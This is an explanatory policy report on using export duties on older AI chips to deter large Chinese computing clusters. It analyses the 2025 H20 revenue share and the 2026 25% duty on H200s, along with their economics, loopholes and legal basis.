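# Export duties on older AI chips as a deterrent to large clusters: cost, evasion and effects on chip vendors

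## What an export duty on older AI chips is and how it could deter large clusters

An export duty is a charge that a government collects on goods sent to another country. Argentina levies one on soybeans and Indonesia on palm oil. The proposal here would apply one to older artificial intelligence (AI) chips sold to a rival country. The exporting government would allow the sales rather than ban them, but tax them so heavily that a very large computing cluster made of such chips would be unprofitable. Vendors would keep part of a foreign market, small buyers could still get chips, and the treasury would gain revenue. No published study appears to fully work out the idea. The nearest real cases are two American charges on chips bound for China, a 15% share of sales in 2025 and a 25% duty in 2026.

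"Export duty" here means any charge that falls on chips because of their export, whatever its legal name. *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that the export-control statute forbids fees in connection with licence applications. The US government therefore collects its 25% charge as an import tariff, while the chips pass through the country on their way from factories in Taiwan to buyers in China.

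### Accelerators, generations and clusters

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to train and run AI models. Most of that work is multiplying large tables of numbers, and an accelerator does thousands of the individual multiplications at once. Nvidia, the dominant vendor, releases its accelerators in generations, each with a new internal design: Ampere (2020, the A100), Hopper (2022, the H100, H200 and H20), Blackwell (2024, the B200 and B300) and then Rubin.

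Each generation of Nvidia's data-centre chips is much faster than the last and only somewhat more expensive. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, traced these chips from the mid-2000s to 2025. Speed in 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years, while release prices took about five years to double. Speed per dollar rose by about 41% a year. At that pace, a chip designed two years ago that still sells at its launch price gives roughly half the computing per dollar of a new one, even before any export duty.

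A cluster is a large number of accelerators networked so that they can work on one job, such as training a model. A buyer who cannot get the best chips can therefore often use a larger number of weaker ones instead. The B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip that Nvidia was reportedly preparing for China, was to have half the B300's speed at about half its price. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Institute for Progress, 2025) estimated that a training cluster of B30As would cost only about 20% more than a B300 cluster with the same peak performance and memory bandwidth. US officials had worried about such substitution earlier, and Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) quotes the US export-control agency on the need to block the workaround of "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips".

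Substituting chips from an older generation costs more. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the B300's peak performance at 3.54 times that of the H200 and 23.6 times that of the H20. At those ratios, 100,000 H200s match about 28,000 B300s, and 100,000 H20s match about 4,200. The B300 also delivers 2.57 times as much peak performance per dollar as the H200 and 5.16 times as much as the H20. These peak figures leave out memory speed, the power and floor space that the extra chips need, and the time that chips in a large cluster spend waiting for data from one another.

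### Banned, licensed and unrestricted chips

US export rules grade chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 300 × 16 = 4,800. If a chip can handle several bit lengths, the highest score counts. The rules also use performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. This separates modern designs from large old ones.

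The main thresholds date from October 2023, when the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A data-centre chip needs a full licence for China if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Weaker chips in a band just below those thresholds go through a lighter procedure, in which the exporter applies at least 25 days before shipment, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Chips below that band need no licence on performance grounds, though other restrictions, such as blacklists of particular buyers, can still apply.

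The agency at first presumed that it would refuse licences for chips above the lines, which amounted to a ban. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second, if the exporter meets a list of conditions.

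| Status for China | Test | Nvidia examples |
|---|---|---|
| Banned in practice | At or above either of the January 2026 ceilings | B300 |
| Exportable under licence | Above the 2023 thresholds but below both ceilings; also chips that the government has singled out | H200; H20 |
| Unrestricted | Below the 2023 thresholds and not singled out | L2, L20 |

Nvidia's specifications give the H200 a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the 2023 threshold, and the H20 a TPP of about 2,370. The H20 stayed under the performance limits, as Nvidia designed it to, but the US government later required a licence for it anyway.

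In the proposal, an "older chip" is an accelerator at least one generation behind the vendor's best that the vendor may still export, freely or under licence. The H200 qualifies, but its export requires a licence, which limits the evidence the American charges can provide about a duty's effect. If few H200s reach China, it is unclear from the number alone whether the duty deterred buyers or officials were slow to approve sales. Isolating the duty's effect would require a chip that anyone may export after paying the duty, and neither American charge has applied to such a chip.

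### From the duty to a smaller cluster

The duty is meant to raise the price of older AI chips, which would make clusters more expensive and lead buyers to build fewer or smaller ones, though each of these steps can fail.

The duty can deter large clusters only if the exporter pays it. A buyer who obtains smuggled chips or rents chips in a third country over a network gets the computing without the duty.

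The duty also has to affect the buyer. Economists call the share of a duty that raises the buyer's price "pass-through"; the seller bears the rest. A vendor with a wide profit margin may cut its price to keep the market, so that the buyer pays little more than before. A vendor that cannot make enough chips for all its customers could instead stop selling to the taxed ones, which would also deter the cluster, but through scarcity rather than price.

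Chips are also only part of what a cluster costs. Buildings, power, cooling and networking equipment make up the remainder, and a duty on chips leaves most of that alone. If *s* is the share of chips in the cost of the cluster, *p* the pass-through and *t* the duty rate, the cost of the cluster rises by

*s* × *p* × *t*.

Suppose chips make up 60% of a cluster's cost and the duty is 50%. The cluster then costs 30% more if the vendor passes the full duty on to the buyer, or 15% more if the vendor absorbs half of it.

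The most doubtful part of the argument is that 15% or 30% would deter anyone. The Institute for Progress thought that state subsidies could easily cover the 20% penalty on a B30A cluster, and the same subsidies could pay a duty. A uniform price increase also drives away the buyers who gain least from a chip first. A company racing to train a leading model probably gains more from each chip than a university laboratory or a small cloud firm does, so a rising duty may drive out small users well before it deters the large clusters the policy targets.

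A duty's effect also depends on the buyer's alternatives. The break-even duty is the rate at which taxed older chips cost as much per unit of useful computing as the buyer's next-best option. Above that rate the buyer switches, which prevents a large cluster only if the next-best option is too scarce or too slow. For a Chinese company, the obvious candidate is Huawei's Ascend 910C. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the H200 as only marginally more powerful than the 910C, but they also cite an estimate that Huawei's production capacity in 2025 was 5.3% of Nvidia's. While that shortage lasts, a duty could deter large clusters. Once it ends, a high duty would mostly lead Chinese companies to build their clusters with Huawei's chips instead.

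### How a duty differs from a quota and a ban

An export duty sets how much is added to a chip's price and lets the market determine how many are sold, while a quota limits the number sold and lets the market determine the price. Suppose a chip sells for $30,000 at home, and foreign buyers would take 100,000 at that price but only 60,000 at $45,000. If sellers pass a duty of $15,000 per chip on to buyers in full, foreign sales fall to 60,000 and the government collects $900 million. A quota of 60,000 chips has the same effect on price and quantity, but the $900 million goes to whoever holds the right to sell or resell the chips, unless the government auctions that right.

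A quota and a duty have different effects when demand changes. If foreign buyers suddenly want twice as many chips, a quota holds the number at 60,000 and the price rises. Under the duty, the price stays at $45,000 and the number doubles, if the vendor can make that many. This is a serious weakness of the duty for a government that wants to limit another country's computing power, because demand for AI chips has changed quickly and officials would have to keep guessing the right rate.

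Current US policy combines a duty with a cap on quantity. Under the January 2026 rule, an exporter must certify that total shipments of a chip to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. When such a cap binds, a moderate duty does not change the quantity exported. If the cap alone would push the foreign price 40% above the home price, a 25% duty only moves part of that gap from the seller to the treasury.

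A ban sets the legal quantity at zero, but economists often point out that in practice it usually works like a large tax. Some goods still get through, at a price that covers the smuggler's costs and risks, and that premium affects the buyer much as a duty would. The government does not choose the rate, which depends on how well it enforces the ban, and the smuggler keeps the money. Smuggling would also undercut a high export duty. If smuggling adds 30% to the price of a chip, buyers who are willing to break the law have little reason to pay a duty of 100% and will face an effective rate of about 30% instead, so a high duty needs nearly as much policing as a ban.

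### Flat rates and split orders

A government can set the duty as a percentage of the goods' declared value (an ad valorem duty) or as a fixed sum per unit (a specific duty). The choice matters for chips because their prices fall as they age. A 25% duty on a $30,000 chip is $7,500, but it falls to $3,750 once the price drops to $15,000, although the chip computes as fast as before. A specific duty of $7,500 would stay the same, making it 50% of the lower price. It also gives exporters no reason to understate the price. But a fixed sum per chip is proportionally highest on the weakest and cheapest models. A duty per unit of TPP avoids this. At 50 cents per unit, the duty would be about $7,900 on an H200 and $1,200 on an H20.

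None of these versions singles out large clusters. At $30,000 a chip, a 25% duty adds $7,500 per chip, which comes to $60,000 for an eight-chip server and $750 million for a 100,000-chip cluster. Both buyers' chip costs rise by the same proportion, so the duty gives the large buyer no more reason to give up than the small one. If the large buyer negotiates a volume discount, it pays less duty per chip under an ad valorem duty.

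The natural fix is a rate that rises with the size of the order. Suppose the first 1,000 chips a buyer orders carry a duty of 10% and all further chips 100%. A company that orders 100,000 chips at $30,000 each owes about $2.97 billion in duty. If it instead orders through 100 firms that each buy 1,000 chips, the duty is $300 million. The saving of nearly $2.7 billion would pay for many shell companies, and once the chips have arrived, nothing prevents their owner from connecting them into one cluster. The buyer could also reduce the duty without deceiving anyone by spreading its purchases over several years.

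Export-control officials have dealt with this problem before by counting computing power instead of shipments. Licence applications for advanced AI chips must include a purchase order and the total TPP of each item, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces US trade rules. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went further. One of its licence exceptions capped the TPP each recipient could receive in a calendar year and required exporters to give notice before any shipment of 3,200,000 TPP or more, about 200 H200s, according to a summary on the legal-news site JD Supra. The US government never enforced that rule and has now rescinded most of it. Its November 2026 rule on remote access instead sets a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, about 760 H200s, for the computing that a data centre provides to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries.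 The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that regulators add up the total across data centres that operate as one system, so splitting a cluster between buildings does not bring it below the threshold.

To charge a duty that rose with cluster size, a government would need the same information about who ultimately owns each buyer, what that owner has bought before, and where the chips are now running. Customs officers do not learn this from a shipment at the border. A government that collected this information could refuse large orders instead of taxing them, and much of the appeal of a duty is that the government does not have to examine every buyer.

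## The 15% share of H20 and MI308 sales agreed in August 2025

The first American charge on AI chips bound for China was a 15% share of the revenue from two older models, Nvidia's H20 and the MI308 from Advanced Micro Devices (AMD). President Trump negotiated it in August 2025 in exchange for export licences. The Chinese government was discouraging purchases at the same time, so little can be learned from the charge about how buyers respond to a duty. It is more useful for studying how a vendor responds when it already holds the chips and has few other customers for them.

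### The stop in April 2025

In early 2025 Nvidia and AMD could still sell the H20 and MI308 in China without a licence. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered over 1.3 million H20s worth more than $16 billion, according to the Institute for Progress, which urged the US government to block the shipments. The institute said the orders were together more than six times the size of Colossus, then the world's largest AI cluster, and enough to more than double China's stock of H20s.

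By peak arithmetic speed, 1.3 million H20s match only about 55,000 of Nvidia's B300s. The institute argued that the H20 was more valuable than this comparison suggests because it suits inference, which means running a model that has already been trained. A chip must read much of the model from memory to produce each word of an answer, so memory speed matters more than arithmetic speed, and the H20 has fast memory. The institute put it 20% ahead of the banned H100 at inference. Inference had also become part of building new models, because developers use it to generate synthetic training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training reinforces the successful ones.

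A separate US rule forbids exporting such chips to China for use in a "supercomputer", a facility above a set threshold of computing performance. The institute calculated that the three buyers could stay below the threshold only by spreading the order over about 500 data centres with fewer than 2,700 H20s each. It thought this unlikely because AI data centres gain so much from scale. It also suspected that Tencent had already broken the rule, because training the company's Hunyuan-Large model in a facility below the threshold would have taken at least four months. This evidence is indirect, since Tencent had not disclosed how long the training took, and it is weaker than the argument based on the size of the order.

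Acting on the same concern, the government told Nvidia on April 9 that it now needed a licence to export the H20 to China. Mobile World Live reported that the official reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or its speed of communication with other chips, so Nvidia could not avoid it by selling a version with slower arithmetic but equally fast memory.

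Nvidia at first expected to write off as much as $5.5 billion. In its results for the quarter to April 27, Nvidia (2025) recorded a charge of $4.5 billion for excess H20 stock and purchases it had committed to make from suppliers. It sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the same quarter. AMD recorded a charge of about $800 million for the MI308 in the following quarter.

### The August agreement

In July the administration announced that it would allow the sales after all, but it held back the licences. According to the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed on the 15% payment on August 6, and the Commerce Department approved licences two days later. At a news conference on August 11, Trump recalled telling Huang, "I want you to pay us something", and asking for 20% before settling for 15%. In Trump's account, the payment was the price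 of approval, and the rate was unrelated to how many chips China should receive.

AMD accepted the same terms. The government published no regulation on when the companies had to pay or which costs they could deduct first. A formal rule would have had to get around the constitutional ban on export taxes, which may be one reason none appeared. Fortune (2025) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent nonetheless presented the arrangement as a model for other companies that wanted to sell sensitive technology to China.

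Both companies told investors that US officials expected the payment, but neither described it as a debt. In its August 27 quarterly report, Nvidia wrote that officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving 15% of the revenue from licensed H20 sales but had not published a regulation requiring it. The company warned that a request for the money could expose it to litigation, raise its costs and help competitors outside the arrangement. TechRepublic's *Nvidia Awaits Rules on US Plan to Take 15% of China Sales* reported Nvidia's position that it owed nothing until it saw "a true regulatory document". AMD used almost the same language about the MI308 in its February 2026 annual report, when there was still no regulation.

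### What the companies sold and paid

Nvidia had shipped no H20s under the new licences by late August. It reported earning about $50 million from these sales by late October, and officials by then expected a share of "15% or more". The total was still only about $60 million when Nvidia published its annual report in February 2026. AMD sold more, earning about $390 million from MI308 sales to China in the last quarter of 2025, according to its results for that quarter.

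A 15% share of these sales comes to $9 million from Nvidia and about $59 million from AMD. Neither company mentions a payment where it describes the arrangement, so it is unclear whether the treasury received this money.

The Chinese government most likely caused Nvidia's low sales. After American legislators proposed mandatory features for AI chips in 2025, Chinese officials publicly questioned whether the H20 contained built-in vulnerabilities. Nvidia denied that it did but acknowledged that the allegation discouraged customers. In September, China's antitrust regulator published a preliminary finding that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by offering them degraded products to comply with US export controls. A year later, Nvidia (2026) told investors that the Chinese government had restricted the licensed sales and that it had been unable to sell its H20 inventory.

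This is Nvidia's own explanation, and the licences may also have limited sales because they covered only certain products and customers. But the 15% share can explain very little of the fall. H20 revenue dropped almost 99%, from $4.6 billion in a single quarter to about $60 million in total under the licences, and Nvidia did not consider itself bound to pay the charge.

AMD's sales are not good evidence about the charge either. Sun (2026) reported that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said the chips shipped in the last quarter filled orders from earlier in 2025 and had been waiting for a licence. The $390 million in sales shows that some Chinese buyers still wanted American chips despite the official discouragement, but not whether anyone would have placed a new order at a price that included the charge.

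### Why 15% could hardly deter sales

The reported order of 1.3 million H20s for $16 billion implies a price of about $12,300 per chip. At that price, the government gets $1,845 and Nvidia keeps $10,455. Nvidia had already made the chip, or committed to paying for much of it, and had recorded the cost as a loss in April. It could not recover that money by refusing to sell. If the alternative was to scrap the chip for nothing, selling was worthwhile at any government share that left Nvidia more than the small cost of delivery.

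Nvidia can still avoid the cost of making chips it has not yet produced. Its accounts allow a rough estimate of that cost. In the quarter to July 2025, it sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China and reversed $180 million of its earlier charge as a result. If the $180 million was the full cost of those chips, an H20 costs about 28% of its selling price to make, or $3,400 at a price of $12,300.

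| Government's share | Nvidia keeps per chip | Gain from selling a chip already made, compared with scrapping it | Gain from making and selling a new chip |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 15% | $10,455 | $10,455 | $7,055 |
| 50% | $6,150 | $6,150 | $2,750 |
| 75% | $3,075 | $3,075 | −$325 |
| 90% | $1,230 | $1,230 | −$2,170 |

On these figures, a share of about 72% would make new H20s unprofitable, but even 90% would not stop Nvidia from selling its existing stock. The 72% estimate assumes that Nvidia has spare factory capacity. If it does not, each new H20 also costs Nvidia the profit on whatever it could have made instead.

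AMD's accounts support the same conclusion. When it sold $390 million of MI308s, it reversed about $360 million of its earlier charge. A 15% payment would have left it with about $332 million. If those chips had cost AMD $360 million, it would not have recovered its costs, but it would still have been $332 million better off than if it had scrapped them.

Vendors could also sell the chips elsewhere instead of scrapping them, as Nvidia did in its $650 million sale outside China. A vendor that can sell a chip elsewhere for *A* prefers the taxed sale at price *P* only while the government's share is below 1 − *A*/*P*. If another customer would pay half the Chinese price for an H20, Nvidia would sell to China at any share below 50%, but if that customer would pay 90% of the Chinese price, a share just over 10% would be enough to send the chip elsewhere. The argument therefore depends on how many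 H20s customers outside China wanted. Richard Windsor, an industry analyst, doubted in April that there was much demand, because the H20 has only about 14% of the H100's computing throughput. At $12,300 each, the $650 million sale covered about 53,000 chips, or 4% of the number that the three Chinese companies had reportedly ordered.

The charge also gave Nvidia little reason to raise its price. A vendor with stock to clear and no further production costs sets the price that brings in the most revenue. That price is the same whether the vendor keeps all of the revenue or 85% of it, so none of the charge is passed on to buyers. The charge has a small effect on the price of new chips. Because Nvidia keeps 85 cents of each dollar, it would price a chip that costs $3,400 to make as if it cost $4,000 and there were no charge. If demand falls linearly as the price rises, a dominant seller passes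 on half of that $600 increase, which adds $300, or about 2.4%, to the price of an H20.

Even the largest plausible price increase would have been modest. To keep its full $12,300 after paying the government, Nvidia would have had to charge about $14,470, or 17.6% more. If chips make up 60% of a cluster's cost, that would have raised the cluster's cost by about 10.6%, roughly half the 20% increase that the Institute for Progress thought subsidies could easily cover.

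### The economists' objections and the case for the sales

Economists mostly criticised the agreement as a tax, and few treated it as a way to limit Chinese computing. The Tax Policy Center argued that export taxes are inefficient because they push firms to make and sell products the tax does not cover. It expected this one to make American chips more expensive and less competitive in China, and to encourage Chinese companies to develop their own. It also expected more smuggling, and asked what would stop a vendor from selling to China through a middleman in another country. Firms had similarly avoided the 2018 US tariffs on Chinese goods by shipping the goods through Vietnam.

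These objections are strong against a duty of 50% or 100% but weaker at 15%. A smuggler who avoids the charge on an H20 saves at most $1,845, and the price in China probably would not have risen much. The Tax Policy Center's other complaint, that the sales would speed up China's military and commercial AI work, is more serious at a low rate because most of the chips are still sold.

Forecasts of the revenue were small but still proved far too high. The Tax Policy Center cited a Wall Street estimate of about $2 billion. SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Will Benefit Little from Chip 'Export Tax,' Economic Advisory Firm Says* reported that Oxford Economics, an advisory firm, expected at most around $1.5 billion. At a 15% share, those amounts would require between $10 billion and $13 billion of chip sales to China. Nvidia and AMD reported about $450 million of sales up to early 2026.

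Adam Slater, lead economist at Oxford Economics, acknowledged that export taxes can benefit a country with a large share of a market, since foreign buyers with few alternatives pay part of the tax. He thought that few American products met this condition and that such taxes erode dominant positions over time, as customers look for other suppliers. AI chips are among the better candidates for such a tax because Nvidia is so far ahead of its competitors. But Nvidia already charges high prices because of that lead, so a moderate tax comes mostly out of its profit and raises little extra money from Chinese buyers.

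The agreement also gave the government a financial interest in the exports it was supposed to control. William Reinsch, a trade specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), wrote in its *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?* that the agreement signalled that "U.S. national security is up for sale". The conflict would be sharper for a duty meant as a deterrent, because such a duty raises the least money when it deters the most sales. A government that has come to rely on the revenue will be tempted to set the rate low enough for sales to continue.

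Supporters of the sales argued that the US gains when Chinese developers build on American chips and software. According to Capital Brief, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that "America's AI technology stack can be the world's standard" if American companies compete globally. Reinsch also describes the argument that revenue from the sales helps American companies pay for their next generation of products. On this view, a 15% charge is tolerable because it barely reduces sales, while a duty high enough to prevent large clusters would push the biggest Chinese developers towards domestic chips.

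Reinsch doubted both this case and the case for a ban, because China intends to develop its own advanced chips whether or not the US sells to it. China's response to the H20 supports that doubt. The Chinese government discouraged its companies from buying the chip even after the US government had approved the sales at a modest charge.

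## The 25% duty on H200 chips bound for China, January 2026

The second American charge applies to a much stronger chip than the H20 and, unlike the 15% share, has a published legal basis. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 in China in exchange for a 25% payment. The Congressional Research Service notes that he did not specify what the 25% would be a share of. The administration put the deal into effect in mid-January 2026 through two documents. Proclamation 11002, the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), imposes a 25% duty on the chips when they enter the United States, without mentioning China. A separate licence rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which does not mention the duty, allows the exports but requires the chips to be tested in the United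 States first.

### One chip's route from Taiwan to China

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the H200 in Taiwan, but Nvidia cannot ship it directly from there to a Chinese customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security offers case-by-case review only for chips exported from the United States. It still presumes it will refuse a licence to ship the same chip to China from anywhere else.

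Nvidia therefore has to send the chip to the United States and declare it to customs. The exemptions for American uses do not cover chips bound for China, so the importer owes 25% of the chip's declared value. An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States then checks the chip's speed, memory and connections against the licence application. The laboratory may test a sample from each batch instead of every chip. Once the Bureau has the laboratory's certificate, Nvidia can ship the chip to China under its licence.

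The tests have some use of their own, because a chip's specifications decide whether it qualifies for a licence, but a laboratory in Taiwan could measure the same specifications. The Congressional Research Service cites press reports that it is "widely accepted" that the American review exists to let the government collect its 25%. The law firm White & Case reads the two documents the same way in *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*. At the signing, White House staff secretary Will Scharf described the targets as chips "transshipped through the United States" on their way to buyers abroad, according to Transport Topics' *Trump Backs Nvidia Deal With China, Adds Chip Tariff*.

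The duty's official purpose is to protect national security by encouraging domestic chip production. The proclamation cites a finding that the United States fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs. Trump gave a simpler reason at the signing, saying "we're going to be making 25% of the sale of those chips, basically". Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the exports themselves, saying that H200 sales "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. None of these statements describes the duty as a way to limit the size of Chinese clusters.

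### Which chips pay

The duty covers chips in two narrow performance bands, which the White House defined in an annex to the proclamation. The first band covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second. It includes the H200, which has a TPP of about 15,800 and bandwidth of 4,800. The second band covers a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 and bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200, and includes AMD's MI325X.

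The licence rule is much broader than the duty, since it opens case-by-case review to any chip below its two ceilings. A chip can be eligible for export and owe no duty. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, pointed out this mismatch. Nvidia's H100 is the most important example. It matches the H200's peak arithmetic speed, but its memory bandwidth of about 3,350 gigabytes per second puts it below the band the duty covers. A Chinese developer could train models on H100s with a moderate loss of efficiency, and Nvidia would owe no duty on them. The number of H100s still for sale limits this route, but a government that wanted to deter large clusters would still have to tax every chip it licensed.

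Nvidia could not easily repeat its H20 approach of designing a new chip just outside the bands. Only chips already on sale in the United States in January 2026 qualify for the easier review. The number that may go to China also depends on American sales of the same product, so a model made only for China would have an allowance of zero.

The duty also applies to "an article that contains" a covered chip, so importers cannot avoid it by building H200s into servers abroad. Customs then charges 25% on the whole server. If the other parts of an eight-chip server are worth $60,000, the importer owes $15,000 more than on the chips alone. The annex lists three tariff subheadings for data-processing machines and their parts, while tariff schedules normally put bare integrated circuits under a separate heading. An importer could therefore argue that an H200 without its circuit board falls outside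 the duty, although the annex also describes the covered goods as including "a logic integrated circuit".

### Routes around the duty

Most of the obvious ways to avoid the duty run into either the proclamation or the licence rule.

| Route | Obstacle | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Ship from Taiwan directly to China | The Bureau presumes that it will refuse the licence | Smuggling |
| Reclaim the duty when the chip leaves the United States | The proclamation allows no refund | Little |
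| Keep the chip in a foreign trade zone | The laboratory must test it in US customs territory | Little |
| Claim an American use, then export the chip | The export still needs a licence | Sale of used chips |
| Send chips to a Chinese company's data centre in a third country | The Bureau presumes that it will refuse the licence | Renting from a non-Chinese owner |
| Declare a low value | Ordinary customs rules on valuation | Possibly a large reduction |

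The duty would have little effect without its ban on refunds. US customs normally refunds up to 99% of the duty on imported goods that later leave the country, which is known as drawback. With a full 99% refund, a $6,750 duty on an H200 would fall to $67.50.

A foreign trade zone is a site inside the United States that customs law treats as outside the country's customs territory. Duty is payable only when goods leave the zone for the American market, so goods can pass through a zone to another country duty-free. The proclamation requires importers to admit H200s to a zone under "privileged foreign status", which fixes the chip's tariff classification on arrival, so assembling it into another product inside the zone does not lower the rate. That clause alone would not stop an importer from moving chips through a zone to China without paying duty. The licence rule prevents this by requiring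 the laboratory to do its tests in customs territory.

The exemptions for American uses are broad. They include data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, repairs, research, startups, consumer products, civil industry and the public sector, and the Commerce Secretary may add others. White & Case found no instructions on how importers should prove such a use, though customs officials require documents for similar exemptions. An importer who falsely claimed an American use would still need a licence to export the chip. Reselling used chips is a more plausible way to avoid the duty. An American cloud company could import H200s free of duty, run them for three years and then sell them to China, because neither the proclamation nor the licence rule sets a minimum period of American use.

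Another possible gap is in Chapter 98 of the US tariff schedule, which sets special terms for certain imports. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warned that some goods entering under this chapter may be exempt. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's guidance, *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products*, also leaves such goods subject to the chapter's own terms. One provision, which closely fits the H200's route, lets companies import goods temporarily for testing without paying duty if they post a bond and export the goods within a set period. But it excludes goods imported for sale, and officials could apply that exclusion to chips that already have a buyer in China.

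Reason's *Trump's 25 Percent Tariff on Chip Imports Is Really an Export Tax* also raised the possibility that a trade deal announced the same week might exempt the chips from the duty. Under the deal, Taiwanese companies building American chip factories could import 2.5 times their planned US capacity duty-free during construction. TSMC might qualify, but it is unclear whether the allowance would also cover chips that Nvidia imports for export to China.

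The government can deal with all these gaps by refusing an export licence to a company that uses a loophole, even a legal one. A duty on chips that anyone could export without a licence would lack this protection, and lawmakers would have to close the gaps in the text of the law.

### The volume cap and the customer checks

A chip's exports to China are capped at 50% of its American sales from launch to the date of the application, with both measured by total processing performance (TPP). The cap covers all Chinese buyers together, so a buyer cannot get around it by splitting an order among shell companies.

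The limit is high. In *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, cites estimates that Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s in the United States. He concludes that about 1 million could go to China, and possibly 1 million H100s as well. CNAS (2026), a Washington research group, put the total at almost 900,000 H200-equivalents, more than twice what it expected Chinese factories to produce that year. A million H200s would be enough for ten clusters of 100,000 chips, and the rule does not prevent a single company from buying them all. If they sold for $27,000 each, the duty would raise up to $6.75 billion.

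Exporters must also describe how the Chinese customer will screen its own users and physically protect the chips. If the customer rents out computing power, the exporter must list the customer's intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. The exporter must also confirm that no military user will gain access. These checks concern who uses the chips, so a civilian company could pass them with a cluster of any size.

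McGuire called the policy "strategically incoherent" because its conditions would probably block most sales if officials applied them faithfully, and would address none of the concerns behind the controls if officials applied them loosely. Exporters must certify, for example, that Chinese orders will not delay any American order for advanced chips or take factory capacity from American customers. McGuire doubted that exporters could credibly certify this while high-bandwidth memory was scarce, but also thought that the Commerce Department would struggle to disprove their claims. The promise to exclude military users has the same problem. The US Defense Department lists Tencent, a likely buyer, as a Chinese military company. CNAS also judged the safeguards almost entirely unenforceable and noted that the administration could change the rule or approve exports above the cap.

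A duty is easier to enforce than these promises in one respect, because customs officials can see whether an importer has paid. But a 25% duty does little to limit the amount of computing power China gets, which is McGuire's main worry. McGuire estimated that 1 million H200s would increase the AI computing power installed in China in 2026 by 250%, compared with relying on domestic chips alone. Applying the same formula to Nvidia's newer GB300 could allow 2.5 million of those chips in 2027 and raise that year's installations by over 1,000%. McGuire preferred to ban all AI chip exports to China.

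### The value on which customs charges 25%

The proclamation imposes a 25% duty on the value of an import, which is not necessarily the price that the Chinese customer pays, although Trump's phrase "25% of the sale" suggests that it is. In its guidance, U.S. Customs and Border Protection tells importers to report the "entered value" without explaining which sale determines it.

General US customs law normally values an import at the price paid for it when sold for export to the United States. The sale to a Chinese customer is a sale for export to China, so its price may not count. The importer could instead use the price at which one Nvidia company sells the chip to another (the transfer price) or the price Nvidia pays its manufacturers. Either could be far below the Chinese price, most of which may be Nvidia's profit and its return on designing the chip. Importers must add the value of parts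 and foreign design work they supplied to the manufacturer, but not the value of design work done in the United States, where Nvidia does much of its own.

The effect could be large. Suppose that a Chinese company pays $27,000 for an H200.

| Declared value | Basis | Duty at 25% | Duty as a share of the $27,000 price |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| $27,000 | Price paid by the Chinese customer | $6,750 | 25% |
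| $7,560 | 28% of the price, the manufacturing share estimated earlier for the H20 | $1,890 | 7% |
| $4,000 | Illustration only | $1,000 | 3.7% |

The $4,000 figure is a hypothetical low transfer price, and there is no evidence that Nvidia has declared such a value. Declaring $4,000 per chip instead of $27,000 would reduce the duty on 100,000 chips by $575 million. To still collect $6,750 per chip at the lower value, the government would need a rate of about 169%.

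Customs officials can reject a transfer price if the relationship between the two companies influenced it. The Bureau also receives the Chinese customer's purchase order with the licence application, so the government can compare the prices. But if the lower value is lawful, as the price paid to a manufacturer might be, customs could not collect more duty on the basis of that comparison alone. The choice of value would matter more at a higher rate, since each $1,000 taken off the declared value saves $250 in duty at 25% and $1,000 at 100%. A government relying on a high duty would do better to base it on the final sale price or charge a fixed sum per unit of TPP.

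### The legal dispute

Trump imposed the duty under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows the president to "adjust the imports" of a product when the Commerce Secretary finds that those imports threaten national security. The Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that this power includes charging fees on imports. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026, the court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise tariffs. The justices contrasted that statute with Section 232, which does authorise duties, so the ruling did not remove the legal basis of the H200 duty.

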